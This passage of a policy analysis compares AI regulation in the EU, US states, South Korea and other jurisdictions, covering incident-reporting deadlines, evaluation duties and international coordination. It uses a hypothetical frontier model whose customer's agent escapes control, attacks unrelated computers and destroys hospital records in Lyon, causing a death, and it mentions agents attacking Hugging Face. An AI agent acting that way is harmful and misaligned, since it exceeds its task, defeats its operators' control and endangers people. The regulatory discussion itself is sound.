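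Those tests resemble the hacking evaluations that American and British testers run. Zhang and colleagues think the existing system of assessments could form the basis for rules on catastrophic risk, and the legal framework would certainly make that easy. For now, a model could pass the assessment and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

South Korea's science ministry can write detailed rules, investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. It can fine a company at most 30 million won, or about $20,000. Model C's developer takes in that much in roughly two minutes, so the power to order corrections matters much more to a large developer than the fine does. The grace period on fines could end in early 2027.

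### What twenty jurisdictions have built

Many governments that host no frontier developer face the same choice of supervisor, and Schwab and colleagues have mapped what those governments did. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They covered rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original legal texts, used AI to help extract provisions, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

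The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions. Only 85 of them, or 22 percent, are binding law in force, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those 85. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

The study also lists 144 bodies with a role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before they took on that role, mostly as ministries or regulators of a particular industry. Governments created the other 31 specifically for AI, but only four of these have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a draft bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate AI, but only the AI Office can act on what it finds.

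Older regulators do have advantages. A bank supervisor already knows the banks, receives their reports and can punish them, so its guidance has force even without a new statute. An expert on the United Arab Emirates told the researchers that a bank there could risk its licence by ignoring the central bank's AI guidance. But a bank supervisor has authority only over banks, so it can stop them from using Model C but has no power over how the developer trains or tests the model.

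Schwab and colleagues use this pattern to answer Leicht, who thinks that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI. Most of those countries' rules already do this, so his advice differs less from current policy than it seems to. It also leaves open who will deal with risks that arise before anyone deploys a model.

The evaluation rules are even weaker than the rules as a whole. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 let companies or agencies assess themselves and only 30 involve an independent party, with some allowing either. Six of the 136 are binding. Most of the 136 name a type of test but do not define a failing result.

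In their summary, Schwab and colleagues give the study's best-known finding, that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed results they also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as a binding evaluation duty for companies that build models. South Korea separately requires developers of large-scale AI to assess risks, which seems hard to do without any testing. It is safer to say that the EU is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions with both a clear duty to test the most capable models and a supervisor that can test them too.

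Some of the EU's lead also comes from the study's design. The researchers took many of their categories from the EU AI Act, so the Act was bound to fit them well. They left out defense and national security, where some governments may be doing more than they publish. They also recorded each body's formal powers without checking whether it has the staff or money to use them.

### Regulator, tester or prosecutor?

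Suppose Model C's developer states publicly that the model broke into 16 of 50 test programs, when a better test would show 30. The AI Office could demand the records, run its own test and restrict the model. The UK's institute might find the error sooner because it has more technical staff, but only if the developer let it test the model. Even then, the developer could release the model anyway. California's attorney general could sue if the developer had misled the public or broken its own safety framework, but somebody would first have to tell the attorney general that the figure was wrong.

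The argument for a central regulator is that it can go from a suspicion to a test and then to an order without anyone's permission. The drawback is that this concentrates power. If the AI Office is short of staff, or the Commission would rather not upset the US government during trade talks, no national authority in the EU can take over a case about a model.

State attorneys general are much harder to stop from acting. Those in California, New York and Illinois are elected, so the president cannot dismiss them, and one can sue when another decides not to. They also know how to prove that a company broke a promise. But they usually act after harm has occurred, and they may have no case against a company that promised very little in its framework.

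Developers fear a testing institute less than a regulator because it cannot fine them, so they may show it unfinished models and embarrassing results. An institute can also change its tests in a week without consulting a lawyer. But access is voluntary, so an institute that publishes harsh findings may not see the company's next model, which gives it a reason to be gentle. Access is also most likely to fail when it matters most, for instance when a developer is rushing to release a model before a competitor does.

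The United States could fix part of this without copying the AI Office. Congress could give CAISI a legal right to test frontier models and require it to refer serious problems to an official who can order changes. State attorneys general could keep their present role. The September Senate draft seems to have been closer to this than the current voluntary system is, although its override of state laws might have ended the attorneys general's role.

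Developers would object that they could no longer speak openly to CAISI if its findings might lead to an order. Experience in aviation supports this objection where a regulator relies on people to report their own mistakes. The objection is weaker for tests, because an agency with a right of access can run its own instead of relying on the developer's results. The agency would still need the developer's engineers to explain how the model works with its tools and safeguards, and they would probably become more careful about what they said.

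## Can one developer satisfy all the regimes, and can regulators share what they learn?

A frontier developer can comply with the EU AI Act and all three state laws at once, because none of their reporting rules forbids what another requires. It has to write more reports and meet the earliest deadline. Regulators have a harder time sharing what they learn, because the laws give them few ways to send confidential reports abroad and no international body can demand a report from a company.

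### One incident, six recipients

Suppose Model C's developer has signed the Code and sells access to the model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. In early 2027, when all three state laws apply, a customer's agent running on Model C starts attacking computers unrelated to its task. The customer and the developer both try and fail to stop it. The agent breaks into a hospital in Lyon, permanently destroys patient records and shuts down emergency care, and a patient dies. The developer learns all this on Monday 1 March, while other patients are still in danger.

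Under the American state laws, this incident counts as a loss of control that causes a death, and the definition does not require the death to happen in the United States. Under EU law, it counts as both a death and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hospital were in Chicago, the state duties would be the same, but the EU duty would be less certain because the top-tier duties concern risks in the EU.

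| Last day | What the developer sends | Recipient | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Warning that patients are still in danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | The three state laws |
| 3 March | First report on the disruption | AI Office | The Code |
| 4 March | Incident report | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New York |
| 4 March | Incident report | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Illinois |
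| 11 March | First report on the death, unless the 3 March report covers it | AI Office | The Code |
| 16 March | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | California |
| 31 March | First update | AI Office | The Code |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Final report with root cause analysis | AI Office | The Code |

California and Illinois call for the 2 March warning to go to an authority appropriate to the incident, which for a hospital in Lyon is probably a French one. An American company's lawyers may not know whom to contact in France, so they would be wise to find out before an incident happens.

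The developer can reuse most of its work. The three states define an incident the same way and ask for nearly the same short report, so one page could serve all of them. The AI Office asks for much more, so it is easiest to write the European report first and cut it down for the states.

The shorter version must still explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which in practice means the developer has to write that it lost control of its model. The Code doesn't require that label, and a cautious lawyer might prefer to tell the AI Office that the model "may have contributed". But the Illinois bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to statements made in Illinois, so giving two regulators different accounts would be risky.

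The accounts can also diverge later. If the developer discovers on 20 March that it was wrong about the cause, it must tell the AI Office in its next update. It may amend its state reports but does not have to, so officials in three states could be left with the wrong explanation.

None of these rules makes the developer publish the incident report, and California and Illinois exempt such reports from public records requests. But if the developer responds to the incident by materially changing its safety framework, California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The AI Office would receive the same explanation in private. The developer can redact secrets from the public version, but an attentive reader may still guess what happened.

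If a developer reuses its EU framework in California and publishes the same safety margin it promised the AI Office, the state's attorney general can enforce that promise too. A company may therefore keep a detailed framework for the AI Office and a vaguer one for California, even though a single document would be less work.

### Substitutes for state reports

California can accept a federal document in place of its incident-reporting rules, which could leave the state less informed. The document's standards must be at least substantially equivalent, but according to the statute on Counsel Stack, it need not require any report to California. A developer that chose this route might report only to the federal government, and the state would depend on federal officials to share the reports.

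In Illinois, the state agency must designate federal documents that qualify, and a developer that follows one counts as complying with the whole act rather than just the reporting rules. To qualify, a federal document must also require independent audits, so a reporting rule alone would not be enough.

Neither state can accept EU rules this way, even though the Code requires a far more detailed incident report. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have counted developers as meeting some of its requirements if they agreed to be bound by safety and security rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315, which became law, has only the federal route.

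Illinois voters have no say over the Code, and a later revision could weaken it, which is a reasonable argument for leaving out the European option. A legislature could limit that risk by accepting only the July 2025 version, or by accepting European incident reports without the rest of the Code. Either would spare developers some paperwork and give state officials more information than they get now.

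### Who may pass a report to whom

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office will receive reports that matter for American cybersecurity. The most expert American and British bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, test AI systems but have no regulatory powers, so an arrangement would have to settle whether they count as regulators.

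The rules for sharing information in the other direction are narrower. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to listed bodies, which include the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" but no foreign government. "State agencies" probably means each state's own, so it is unclear whether Illinois could even send a report to California. This hardly matters in the Lyon case, because the developer must tell all the regulators involved anyway.

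Sharing matters more for the summaries of internal-use risks that California and Illinois receive, because these may describe models the AI Office does not yet know about. But the summaries are not on the lists of documents that the two states may pass on, and both states must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because internal models are probably the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility.

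Part of the argument for sharing reports is that writing one takes a lot of work and sharing it takes little, so a report that stays in one state office wastes most of the effort. Developers can answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that they will write less if they expect a foreign government to read their reports. The second objection is serious because the states let developers decide how much detail a summary contains.

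A confidentiality waiver would avoid some of this difficulty. Competition authorities reviewing an international merger often ask the companies for permission to discuss confidential documents with one another. AI regulators could ask the same of a developer after an incident like the one in Lyon. A company with something to hide would refuse, but the regulators would at least learn from the refusal where to look.

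### Does the EU set the standard for everyone else?

When the EU adopts a strict rule, other governments sometimes copy it, and companies sometimes follow it worldwide because one standard is cheaper than two. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's evidence for it in areas such as competition policy and data protection, but finds that the AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentation, with governments trying different rules and learning from each other.

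Few governments have copied the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes Peru as the exception and reports that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The American state laws, like the Code, rely on safety frameworks. However, several companies were writing such documents before the Code or the state laws existed, so the similarity does not prove that the states copied Brussels.

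Whether companies will follow the EU's rules elsewhere is more disputed. Schwab and colleagues summarize an April 2026 argument by Joel Christoph that AI differs from data protection. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and after that they had no reason to run a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents. Since building the model is the expensive part, it costs little extra to prepare detailed documents for Europe and less detailed ones for other countries.

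M. V. Iradukunda had reached the opposite conclusion in an October 2025 article for the ILINA Program, predicting that companies that sign the Code will follow it everywhere. Iradukunda argued that all of the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customizing a model for each market is expensive.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Safety rules may eventually require changes to the models themselves, and the EU could then influence practice worldwide if it specified its requirements early enough. The two views disagree mostly about how many of the Code's measures a company can apply only in Europe.

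For Model C, the answer depends on the measure. Protecting the weights only in Europe would be pointless, because a thief needs just one copy. Testing is also hard to divide, because no company would pay twice to learn the same thing about the same model. But the developer runs the filter on hacking requests on its own servers, and could switch it off for customers outside the EU in an afternoon. Iradukunda is therefore wrong to treat every measure as inseparable from the model.

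The developer still has a good reason to keep the filter on everywhere, because a criminal in another country could use the unfiltered version to attack the hospital in Lyon. The developer must reduce systemic risks in the EU wherever the attacker is, and it would have trouble convincing the AI Office that a filter covering only European customers did so.

Companies' conduct so far partly supports both sides. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, while a California official concluded that the same event fell below the state's threshold. Regulators in different places have thus been entitled to different information about the same models, as Christoph would expect. But people in any region can read OpenAI's comparison of its safety work with the Code and the system cards that companies publish with their models.

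The comparison is weaker evidence for Iradukunda's argument than it appears. OpenAI's general safety practices may match the Code because the Code changed them, or because its drafters wrote down what leading companies already did. Stronger evidence would be a measure that a signatory adopted worldwide only after the Code required it. Public examples are hard to find, partly because the AI Office receives the detailed reports in confidence.

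Companies can also keep a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, which work with images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute at the time was largely about data protection, and Meta has not signed the Code, so the case is weak evidence of how signatories would behave. But it shows that a large developer will sometimes give up European customers for a particular model, an option largely missing from both arguments.

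### Making one report readable everywhere

If the regimes differ mainly in the documents they require, the EU could try to make its own documents useful to other governments. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that foreign regulators can also use. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, other governments will design their own templates, and the team may end up preparing five packages. With a common template, the European report could become the cheapest way to satisfy all of them.

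The template would record which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which dangers they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then judge Model C's 16 break-ins out of 50 against Japan's own standard without repeating the test, and governments would not have to agree on how many break-ins are too many.

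A common format might encourage everyone to run the same tests and miss the same dangers. Christoph replies that the format can accommodate different methods, which is true as long as regulators don't come to prefer the results that are easiest to compare. He also concedes that countries trying to build their own AI industry may want domestic evaluation even if it costs more. A common format also doesn't solve the problem of secrecy, because the regulator in Tokyo can read the report only if the developer sends it or the AI Office has permission to share it.

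Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Christoph suggests minimum conditions for their independence and access, and a simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. Accreditation would especially help smaller countries, which could rely on an accredited evaluator's work instead of hiring a team that can test frontier models.

### What the international channels can do

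The natural place to agree on a template is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government testing bodies. Its members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. The United Kingdom is coordinating the network's work in 2026 and has promised guidance on best practice. At workshops in December 2025, participants increasingly agreed on what testers should disclose, but not on how flexible reports should be or how to assess whole systems rather than models.

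The network can make test results easier to compare, but it cannot require companies to take tests, and Christoph's list of its members does not include China. Its technical focus may be an advantage, because engineers from governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to describe an experiment.

Separately, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other and officials had to establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. In July, Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it, and the same uncertainty between rival governments could be dangerous.

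But each government would hesitate to reveal what its companies' models can do. Officials can also share only what they know, and neither country's reporting rules clearly cover an AI agent that escapes without injuring anyone. Better domestic reporting would therefore improve the channel more than better diplomacy would.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and in the November letter that Uuk summarizes, civil society groups ask EU leaders to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board monitors risks to the financial system and coordinates national authorities, but its recommendations are not legally binding. If the proposed board worked the same way, it could notice patterns across several countries' incidents, which no national regulator is well placed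 to do, but it would still need those countries to share their reports.

The EU wants a broader agreement, and Commissioner Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and will probably happen again. The G7 is the easiest place to reach agreement but excludes China, while the G20 and the UN include China and many more governments that could object.

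The Democratic victory in November helps the EU less than it might hope. Congress can pass laws that resemble Europe's, but the president negotiates with Europe on behalf of the United States, and a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Commission President von der Leyen said that working with Congress would take time.

### Coordination without a treaty

Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, doubt that governments can coordinate meaningfully for now. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, they point out that private companies hold the data on what models can do, that rivalry between great powers rules out binding commitments, and that international institutions cannot enforce anything. They expect this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. Leicht adds that no international agreement can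 bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity.

The events of 2026 fit part of this account. The US–China channel came two months after the Hugging Face attack, though the timing alone doesn't prove the attack prompted it. The point about data is now weaker, at least in Europe, because the AI Office can demand a developer's test results and run its own tests. Rivalry remains an obstacle, and nothing in the EU AI Act can remove it.

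C. Hodes, writing in the Techplomacy Foundation's magazine, accepts that the obstacles are structural but expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises gradually become common tests and technical standards. Customers and investors would come to expect these, until ignoring them harmed a company about as much as breaking a law. Safety frameworks have already partly converged in this way. They were voluntary until California made them compulsory, and New York and Illinois then followed, although no treaty or federal statute required them to.

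That example is easier than the international one because the three states share a legal system and regulate the same few companies. Companies' practices can also converge on a low standard, especially if companies measure their risks against their competitors', as Stelling and colleagues found that some do. A common report format would make falling standards easier to see, but someone would still need the power to stop the decline.

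Convergence also favours the countries that are involved when the practice forms. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI was open to countries outside Europe, and eleven took part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues note that none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the treaty's committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. An informal standard could leave out the same countries less visibly, since there would be no negotiation for them to ask to join.
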